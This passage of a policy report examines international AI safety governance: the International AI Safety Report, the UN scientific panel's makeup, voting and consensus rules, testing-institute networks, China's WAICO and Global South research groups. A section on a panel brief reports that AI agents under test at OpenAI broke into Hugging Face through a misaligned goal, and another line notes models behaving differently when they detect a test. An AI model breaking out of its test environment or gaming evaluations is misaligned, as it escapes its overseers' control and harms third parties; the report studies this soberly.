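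A Chinese scientist who has met an American colleague at five meetings is surely more likely to take her call. But during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the useful information was inside companies, and companies and governments had the authority to respond. Trust between scientists helps in such a case only if those scientists can quickly reach the people in charge.

Some scientists and officials took part in more than one of these efforts. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui of the country's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement. Both then contributed to the first Singapore Consensus. Their involvement is the best sign in the lists of participants that contacts made at one meeting led to further work, although Singapore would probably have involved its own officials anyway.

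The dialogues also continued through two years in which the governments held no AI talks. This would have been harder with new participants each time, especially as Chinese and American researchers were growing wary of contact with each other. Keeping the same core participants is therefore worth some loss of variety in talks between rivals.

A research agenda has less need of a stable group of contributors, because they don't have to share secrets or manage a crisis. It also suffers more when none of them knows about a problem. Singapore could replace five of the 14 committee members for each edition and still keep nine who had worked together. If some of the new members came from African, Latin American or South Asian institutions, they would help write the draft instead of commenting on it.

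On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain such systems and to keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories came from 34 countries, nearly three times as many as in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. But signing a letter takes a few minutes, and the number of countries doesn't show how many of the 400 helped write it.

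## Assessment panels: who is chosen and how the text is agreed

Two international bodies now write scientific assessments of AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio chairs one, the International AI Safety Report, and co-chairs the other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Governments have a say in who joins these bodies, but they don't approve the text of the assessments. The equivalent bodies for climate change and biodiversity give governments much more control.

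### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report under Yoshua Bengio. Governments and international organisations nominated people to an Expert Advisory Panel. These advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report includes.

According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the British government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. The institute also tests frontier models and publishes its own research, so it has an interest in how the report's writers judge that research. The announcement describes the secretariat's role as operational support.

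The writers make no specific policy recommendations, and they describe competing views in the text where experts disagree. A reader can learn that a question is open, but usually not how many of the writers hold each view.

The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers also published an update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Bengio told Transformer, a publication about AI, that rival countries have a rational interest in an international agreement. He was speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, but a minister reading the interview could easily miss the distinction.

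### Thirty countries or twenty-nine

Descriptions of the report's government support differ partly because some count only national governments and others include international organisations. Advisers to the first full edition came from 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, while 29 national governments backed the 2026 edition. The International AI Safety Report (2026) announcement gives "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is consistent with 29 governments and three organisations, or 32 in total. The phrase would also fit the first edition's total of 33.

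The net loss of one country is consistent with an American withdrawal, which would fit the US government's rejection of global AI governance. But the totals can't confirm it. Two countries could have left while another joined, and the announcement doesn't list the governments that nominated advisers. Even if the US government withheld its support, American scientists could still take part as independent writers.

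### From a proposal to a UN panel

The High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed the UN panel. UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the advisory body in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The advisory body's members spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis, writes Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

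UN members agreed to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, a text on technology that they adopted in September 2024. They needed another eleven months to settle its terms. On 26 August 2025 they passed General Assembly resolution 79/325, which established the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments receive the panel's reports.

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he wrote that the bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. It also wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries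 strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

Both positions had merit. A country with few AI researchers can't rely on having a scientist on the panel, so a government link may be its best chance to get a question onto the agenda. But the same link would let a government press for changes to findings it disliked. Governments could have been allowed to propose questions but not to change the findings.

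The selection process also changed during the negotiations. One draft included an independent appointment committee, but the next gave states more control, which Global Partners Digital (2025) complained about that June. In the end, the Secretary-General recommended a list of candidates and the General Assembly voted on it.

### Who got the 40 seats

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN AI panel's 40 seats. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection* reports that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates before Guterres made his recommendations. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

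The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists a country for each member. Sorted into the UN's five regional groups, the list looks like this:

| Regional group | Member states | Share of states | Panel members | Share of panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% |
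| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 15 | 38% |

The last group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, has two and a half times as many seats as its share of states would give it, and every other group has fewer than its share. Still, eight African members are a large change from the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety, where no signatory listed an African institution. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

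The members are unpaid. Citizen Portal reports that a UN official expected them to give significant personal time to the work. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that experts from the Global South may already be short of resources in their jobs, which could make representation difficult and lower the quality of the research.

The workload supports that concern. In about three months, the panel met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings, nearly five a week. A company executive whose employer treats this as part of the job can attend more easily than a lecturer in Kampala with a full teaching load. Equal seats do not guarantee an equal part in the writing. Paying someone to cover the lecturer's classes would probably help more than adding another seat.

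### The vote in February 2026

The General Assembly might have appointed the 40 members without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic, an American newspaper.

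The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said it should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

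The panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate bars it from telling governments which policies to adopt. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what governments might later do with the panel's findings. The representative raised no scientific objection to the members, two of whom are from the United States.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine couldn't reject one name without withholding support from the other 39.

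At the meeting, China asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) a core issue. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### How the panel agrees on its text

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Minkara had expected the first annual report in time for the July dialogue, but the panel presented the preliminary report as groundwork for a comprehensive report in 2027.

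The panel's members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and say that nobody is expected to endorse every point. They had full discretion over the content. Three staff members of the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies. The editors answered to the panel on substance.

The general disclaimer doesn't show which points members disputed. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain what happens to minority views. Dignum supported the panel's creation as a member of the advisory body that proposed it.

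The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more explicit rule. It would have let an advisory council amend the text and approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus. The published report could also have included notes of dissent.

Suppose 30 of 40 experts accept the sentence "No current safeguard reliably stops AI agents from breaking their instructions", and ten think there is too little evidence for it. If the panel wants a broad consensus, it may change "reliably stops" to "may fully stop", or keep the sentence and rely on the disclaimer. Either way, readers don't learn that ten experts had doubts. Under a two-thirds rule, the sentence would need 27 votes, so it would pass unchanged. The ten could add a note explaining which evidence they doubted, and a minister could see both the majority's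 view and the reason for caution.

Votes have drawbacks too, because they can turn a scientific question into a contest between groups. A count of 30 to 10 is also a poor guide to the evidence if only six of the 40 voters specialise in the subject. A short explanation of the disagreement is probably more useful than the tally.

Compromise can also affect a definition that nobody formally disputes. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this wording leaves out the people who design and train these systems. He notes that the panel later attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. So the report discusses human responsibility, but a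 government that copied only the definition into a law would leave that discussion out.

### A brief on the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September, about two months after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed the agents to do so. It concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people would keep control of more capable ones.

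The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Bengio made a similar distinction at an event that day, between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which they still disagree. Joëlle Barral, another panel member and a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

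The brief reached governments while the incident was still a current issue, which a process lasting several years could not have done. But the panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel could reduce the risk of errors by publishing outside reviews afterwards and correcting the brief where necessary.

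### What the panel says about countries' capacity to evaluate AI

The panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, and that they depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt.

Access to a model doesn't solve this. In an example from the preliminary report, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital with access to such a system still needs someone who can catch the error before it harms a patient. The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including its tools, its users and their surroundings, because tests of the model alone can miss such problems.

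The panel's suggested remedies include national and regional AI safety institutes, temporary postings of technical staff to regulators, and tests suited to local conditions. In East Africa, for instance, a test for AI-assisted fraud might need to cover mobile payments in local languages. The panel does not estimate what an institute would cost or how many specialists it would need.

The panel writes that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, citing the UN's trade and development agency. The figure appears to be the advisory body's 2024 count, which covered only seven selected initiatives, so "not engaged" is too strong.

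The panel returned to the subject in November in a second brief, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. The panel found that countries can build useful capacity without developing frontier models. It recommended no single route, but noted that test sets made with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages.

Three days later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for improving countries' ability to test AI in local conditions. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported capacity-building network had 27 centres in five regions. Guterres's speech repeated the panel's themes, but he had supported capacity-building before the panel existed.

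### How the Geneva dialogue used the report

The organisers of the dialogue on 6 and 7 July intended the preliminary report to give governments a common scientific starting point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that it would present its findings at the dialogue and that more than 30 of its 40 members would attend.

Governments had five days between the report's publication and the start of the dialogue. They had some preparation, since the General Assembly had heard a briefing on 19 June about the panel's work, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But a small ministry could hardly have consulted its own scientists about a report of nearly 60 pages in five days. The report could inform speeches and conversations in Geneva more easily than change a government's position.

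Delegates discussed the technological gap between countries, one of the report's main subjects, but this is weak evidence of the panel's influence because developing countries had already raised the issue at the February vote. It would be stronger evidence if a government changed its testing policy and cited one of the panel's findings as the reason.

The dialogue also influences the panel. The members said they would take account of the outcomes in Geneva and accept new tasks from UN member states. Governments can therefore affect what the panel studies, even though its conclusions don't need their approval. Capacity-building wasn't among the July report's examples of future briefs, but China had asked for it in February. The panel may have chosen capacity-building for scientific reasons, which would be easier to judge if it published how it selects topics.

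The panel's next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Lessons from climate and biodiversity

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, are the usual models for a scientific panel on AI. In both, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

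| | Time per assessment | Governments' power over the text | Who runs the process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | All member governments set the rules, and a bureau applies them |
| IPBES | About three years | Review drafts and approve the summary | All member governments set the rules, and a bureau applies them |
| UN panel on AI | One year, plus briefs | No approval | Its own co-chairs and vice-chairs set and apply the rules |
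| International AI Safety Report | About one year, plus updates | Nominated advisers comment on drafts | Its chair, with a secretariat in a British institute |

Government approval makes an assessment harder to dismiss, because a minister who has accepted a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily call it foreign propaganda later. But approval also lets governments weaken the text. Oweke writes that the IPCC's approval process has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

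The long cycles result partly from thorough review, but AI changes too quickly for that timetable. If the UN panel had started a seven-year assessment at its first meeting in 2026, it would have published in 2033, well after its members' terms had ended.

A yearly report can still borrow parts of the older model. Governments could have a few weeks to comment on a draft and correct errors about their countries, but nobody would need to approve the final text. The panel could publish each comment with its reply, so readers could see any attempt to soften a finding.

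The UN panel differs most from the IPCC and IPBES in its rules of procedure. The governments that created those two bodies gave all members a forum for settling how to write reports, make decisions and manage conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on detailed rules for the AI panel. Oweke says they instead passed a vague resolution and left the experts to work out the rest. This protects the panel from government interference, but it requires 40 busy people, most of them new to UN procedure, to design an institution while writing its first reports.

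The United Nations University (2025) recommends that assessment panels remain independent and avoid prescribing policy, but draw on social science, local knowledge and the private sector. Drawing on the private sector is especially difficult for AI because companies hold much of the evidence.

### Company ties and conflicts of interest

Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Barral is listed under France, so a count by country alone would not show her connection to an American company.

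Excluding everyone from industry would remove people who know how developers build and test models. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would bar people with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee but allow up to three industry experts in each working group. Companies could then supply knowledge without helping to approve the final report.

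UN rules require panel members to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers orders from an employer, but not shares in a company, research funding or a wish to protect one's own work. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests published with the preliminary report.

The European Medicines Agency publishes experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel could adopt any of these systems without involving governments in its scientific decisions.

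Two passages in the preliminary report show why declarations would help. The panel gives AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI's benefits, and one member works for Google DeepMind. It also includes GigaChat, a model from a large Russian state-owned bank, in a list of open-weight systems, and Ukraine had objected to another member over his ties to a Russian state-owned bank. Both mentions are easy to defend, since AlphaFold is an obvious choice and the list covers models from many regions. Nothing suggests that either member wrote the passage about his or her own employer, but readers wouldn't have to wonder about this if the panel published members' interests and had a rule on who drafts what.

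Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money originally came from technology, gave the panel money or other support. The panel names these donors but doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues don't claim that donors influenced the report, but they recommend pooled funding so that no part of the work depends on one donor.

They also object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The objection is partly fair, because companies produce many benchmark results. However, the panel's estimate of how fast AI agents are improving draws on work by METR, a non-profit that tests models. For many questions about frontier AI there is no better evidence yet, but the panel could at least mark which claims rest on a developer's own tests.

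### Whether two assessments duplicate each other

The two bodies cover many of the same topics. Both discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons, deepfakes and models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and both report that people in poorer regions use AI less. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report as a source on recent progress, and Bengio helped lead both texts. As with the scientists' declarations, a warning that appears in both is therefore not two independent findings.

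The two reports differ more in purpose than in the risks they list. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks. Its 2026 edition is 220 pages long. The UN panel's report is about a quarter of that length and also covers AI's benefits, economic effects, human rights, culture and children. The panel may not cover military uses in its report or briefs, because resolution 79/325 limits it to civilian matters.

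The two assessments also depend on different political support. The British government could stop hosting one, while donors or UN members could weaken the UN panel. Keeping both means governments would still have one assessment if they lost the other, which justifies some duplicated work while the UN panel is new and has no settled procedures.

The main drawback of repeating a review is the time it takes from experts. It would make sense for the International AI Safety Report to review frontier risks in detail, and for the UN panel to check and use that review instead of repeating it. The panel could then spend more time on countries' ability to test AI and on harms outside the main AI countries. Some repetition would still be useful where the evidence is disputed, provided that different people did the second review.

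### What regional balance changes in the text

The preliminary report discusses languages, local conditions and unequal capacity at length. A panel drawn only from rich countries might have left out details such as the Tigrinya example and the fraud test for East Africa. But there is no version of the report by a less varied panel to compare it with, and the International AI Safety Report also drew attention to low adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

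The references suggest that members' expertise mattered at least as much as their nationality. Anna Korhonen, the member from Finland, co-wrote the study behind the estimate that more than 1,000 languages are ready for inclusion in AI systems. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is the first author of another cited study, on improving models for African languages. A panel with eight African members who all worked on computer vision might have written less about African languages than these two did.

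Regional balance can also affect which subjects a panel puts first. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that this reflects the interests of its best-known members. Their complaint fits the report's main warning, that safeguards can't keep up with AI's capabilities, better than it fits the contents as a whole, which include separate sections on inequality, human rights and culture. There is no published account of how members ranked the subjects, so outsiders can't tell whether members from poorer countries agreed with the order or argued against it unsuccessfully.

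The panel could not correct the imbalance in the research it reviewed. It acknowledges that studies of AI's effects come mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies focus more on large firms and formal work. To show that the same technology can affect jobs differently in different countries, it compared the United States with Denmark. A Nigerian member can point out that neither resembles Lagos, where many people work informally, but the panel could not cite evidence from Lagos until someone paid for a study there.

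## Networks of testing institutes and regional research groups

Scientists who want to compare safety tests across countries need to agree on methods and divide the work. Nine countries and the EU do this through a network of government-backed institutes. China has its own association of AI safety experts and has founded an intergovernmental organisation that 38 countries have signed up to. Research groups in the Global Majority have also begun to build their own networks.

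### From Seoul to a network of ten

Leaders of ten countries and the EU set out the idea of a network of AI testing institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted their technical methods to be interoperable, so that one institute could use another's tests. They also considered sharing information about models, monitoring AI incidents together and protecting sensitive research. They said only that these steps "may" happen, so nobody was required to share anything.

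The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it did not sign the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy signed it and belong to the EU, but have no seats of their own.

The network covers 35 countries if all 27 EU states are counted. Kenya is the only African country in it, and no Latin American country is included. India has a safety institute but is not a member, and neither is China.

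### How the members divide the work

The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator in December 2025. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted that month's meeting in San Diego, and the members met again in Seoul in July 2026. Both meetings took place alongside large AI conferences, which saves researchers attending those conferences a separate trip.

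*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes eight principles that the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check the results for faults. They should also report how uncertain the results are and consider whether safeguards work differently in other languages and cultures.

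One principle concerns how hard testers should try to get a model to perform well. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 200 hacking tasks. One uses a plain prompt and records 60 successes, or 30%. The other spends a week improving its prompts, allows three attempts per task, and records 110, or 55%. The first figure can be useful for assessing ordinary use and the second for assessing what a determined attacker might achieve, but readers need to know how each was produced.

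The members finished their first best-practice guide by the time they met in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping records.

Three institutes also wrote articles on questions that the members had left open in San Diego:

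- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, instead of only the model inside it.
- Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test data on biological weapons.
- France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile.

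Larger institutes have had a head start in shaping the common methods. The July guide builds on guidance from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST (2026) said that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests. A small institute can comment on such a text but would struggle to write a rival one.

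The members' announcements mention no voting rule, shared budget or automatic right to test a closed model. Members attend workshops, help write common methods and take part in joint tests. The British and American institutes can test frontier models because they have arrangements with companies in their own countries. A member without a frontier developer at home has to get access some other way.

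### A new name without "safety"

The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development, and connects good measurement with public trust, adoption and jobs. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

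The members still work on dangerous capabilities, as the Canadian article shows, but they have concentrated on evaluation, which was only part of the plan in Seoul. For example, neither the eight principles nor AISI's outline of the guide covers monitoring incidents.

The narrower purpose probably made it easier for the United States to stay. A government that dismisses "speculative risks" can still want reliable measurements of what a model can do. The network would have lost a great deal if CAISI had left, because many frontier developers are American.

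In July 2026 the network still had the same ten members. They planned to write further guidance, with particular attention to AI agents.

### What membership gives Kenya

Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that his country was the only Global South member of the institute network. He evidently does not count Singapore and South Korea, both rich members, as part of the Global South.

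Kenya has influenced at least some of the testing. It took part in the joint exercises in Kiswahili and wrote ten of the tasks on fraud. The principle on languages and cultures also suits Kenya, but Singapore, Japan and others had reasons to want it too, so it is not clear evidence of Kenyan influence.

Thigo's idea of safety is much broader than that principle. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that he included environmental harm, misinformation and accountability throughout an AI system's life. None of these is among the network's eight principles. He may never have proposed them to the network, and a group that writes testing methods could reasonably leave them to others. Still, a country that joins mainly to broaden the definition of safety would probably be disappointed.

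Membership is more useful for a government with a particular decision to make. Suppose Kenya's health ministry is deciding whether clinics should use a chatbot that answers in Kiswahili. Following the French advice, its testers could begin with 50 questions about emergencies. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice on ten of them, the ministry can already refuse to buy it. If it makes no mistakes, the testers still need a larger test, because a chatbot that fails on 2% of such questions has about a 36% chance of answering all 50 without a failure (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

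The guide is available to everyone, so Kenya could use it without belonging to the network. Membership gives Kenya's testers colleagues who can check their methods and a chance to say when those methods don't suit Kenyan clinics, but it doesn't give them the staff to run the tests.

### China's association

China's closest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. After the Bletchley summit and the creation of the British and American institutes, experts with good contacts abroad wanted a Chinese body that could talk to those institutes.

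The association is a coalition of existing organisations:

- universities, above all Tsinghua, which provides its address and telephone number
- government-backed research centres, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- research groups under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

Under this arrangement, the government does not have to choose one organisation to lead on AI safety. The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council.

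As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, but several of its members tested them for text that the government considers harmful to China's image and for dangerous abilities, such as advising someone on how to make a toxic chemical. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

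It is also unclear whom the association can speak for. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. A foreign institute that agrees on a test with the association can't assume that Chinese regulators will require the test or that Chinese developers will use it.

One member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, could make Western institutes wary. It has little connection to AI safety, but it works on industrial policy and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle administration or to represent developers' interests. An American official could see a security risk in either case. The institute network could more easily work with one of the association's testing laboratories on a narrow problem than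 admit the whole association.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government has also founded a much larger body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, also lists Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

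More countries signed over the summer. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam. There were 38 founding members by 12 August, and the Chinese foreign ministry gave the same number in November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. None of the 38 belongs to the G7 or the EU.

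WAICO's legal status at the end of 2026 is less certain. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China says it was the first country to do so. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news agency Tatar-inform. The Russian business website Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

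WAICO has apparently begun to meet anyway. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, where Iranian officials also called for action against military uses of AI.

That request would be hard to meet, because the agreement covers only civilian AI. The Russian scholar Anna Sytnik describes its rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in the council. Members try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority, which is 26 votes if all 38 take part. China could therefore be outvoted, which gives small countries more formal power than they have in most AI initiatives.

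Sytnik doubts that equal votes will give members equal influence over the council's agenda. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and no rule requires members to rotate the leading posts among regions. WAICO can take voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share and no public register of gifts. Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, so Western bias is unlikely to explain her doubts.

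WAICO is not yet a testing network. Its planned work includes common technical standards, training, joint projects and support for open-source AI, but the agreement does not provide for a permanent, independent scientific body. Without one, members that want to know whether a model is safe will have to rely on their own experts, the developer or another country.

Countries that join WAICO may also risk losing their place in Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips and minerals. The US government has drafted a warning to this effect, though it has not adopted it as a rule. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica and the institute network, was still considering its invitation to WAICO when Sytnik wrote. China has meanwhile invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

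### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five founding organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026: Digital Futures Lab, a responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many Global South countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Independent groups could fill part of the gap because they work close to the clinics, schools and courts where people use AI. She announced five projects to begin within a year:

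| Project | Partners named at the launch | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual tests | Collective Intelligence Project and others | Benchmarks in more languages |
| Gender and safety | Global Center for AI Governance, GXD Hub | A list of types of harm, for use in an incident database |
| Public procurement | None | Guidelines for governments that buy AI |
| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Methods suited to the Global South, starting with effects on jobs |
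| Health information | None | Evidence on whether AI tools help clinicians |

These were plans, and Digital Watch reports no budget or staff numbers for them. India's government AI programme supported the founders, and Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure. Microsoft's help could make the tests possible, but the founders would need to be free to publish unfavourable results about Microsoft's products.

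At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a failure that such a network could find. In some local languages, she said, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A chatbot that misses the meaning could fail to recognise an emergency. The network will not be able to check every language for such errors. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50 of them.

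### Regional research groups

The ILINA Program supports African research on AI safety. One of its junior scholars, Grace Chege, has written about whether African researchers can rely on models that foreign companies share. In a discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), she said that these companies decide alone which parts of a model to release. She also expected governments to withhold more information in the name of national security, and warned that African countries could suffer for choosing the wrong AI partner. Kazakhstan's position between WAICO and Pax Silica suggests that this warning was realistic.

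Chege also pointed to a general lack of funding for AI safety in Africa. More foreign donors would help an African group survive the loss of a single grant, but would not protect it from losing access to a foreign model.

In Southeast Asia, the strongest case for regional research concerns crime. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings audience that scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people. He wants evaluators to use local knowledge of how these criminals work when testing how AI could help them. An evaluator in London can measure whether a model writes a convincing fraudulent message, but may not know which part of the operation limits the criminals. If they already have good messages but lack people to answer the replies, the main danger is that AI could answer them, and a test of message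 writing would not measure that.

AI Safety Asia, a Hong Kong organisation, promotes regular contact between officials and experts. It could bring together the people who would need to act on such a test, but its meetings wouldn't produce the measurements.

Latin American researchers are at an earlier stage. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said in the same discussion that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety" and the region has no clear definition of it. Most of the region's AI bills would require risk evaluations or transparency without explaining how to carry them out. She considered Brazil's bill an exception because it includes a detailed method for assessing an algorithm's effects. ITS Rio's project on evaluation methods could help other countries fill this gap if its researchers write something regulators can use.

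Some people in these regions reject the existing agenda altogether. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori master's student in Australia, raised a criticism that better access to frontier models would not resolve. He told the Brookings audience that the AI safety movement had failed because it pursued undefined futures and ignored present harms, such as data centres' use of water and power.

### Joining a network or building one

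Governments and researchers have completed much less than they have announced:

| Body | Completed | Announced or unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
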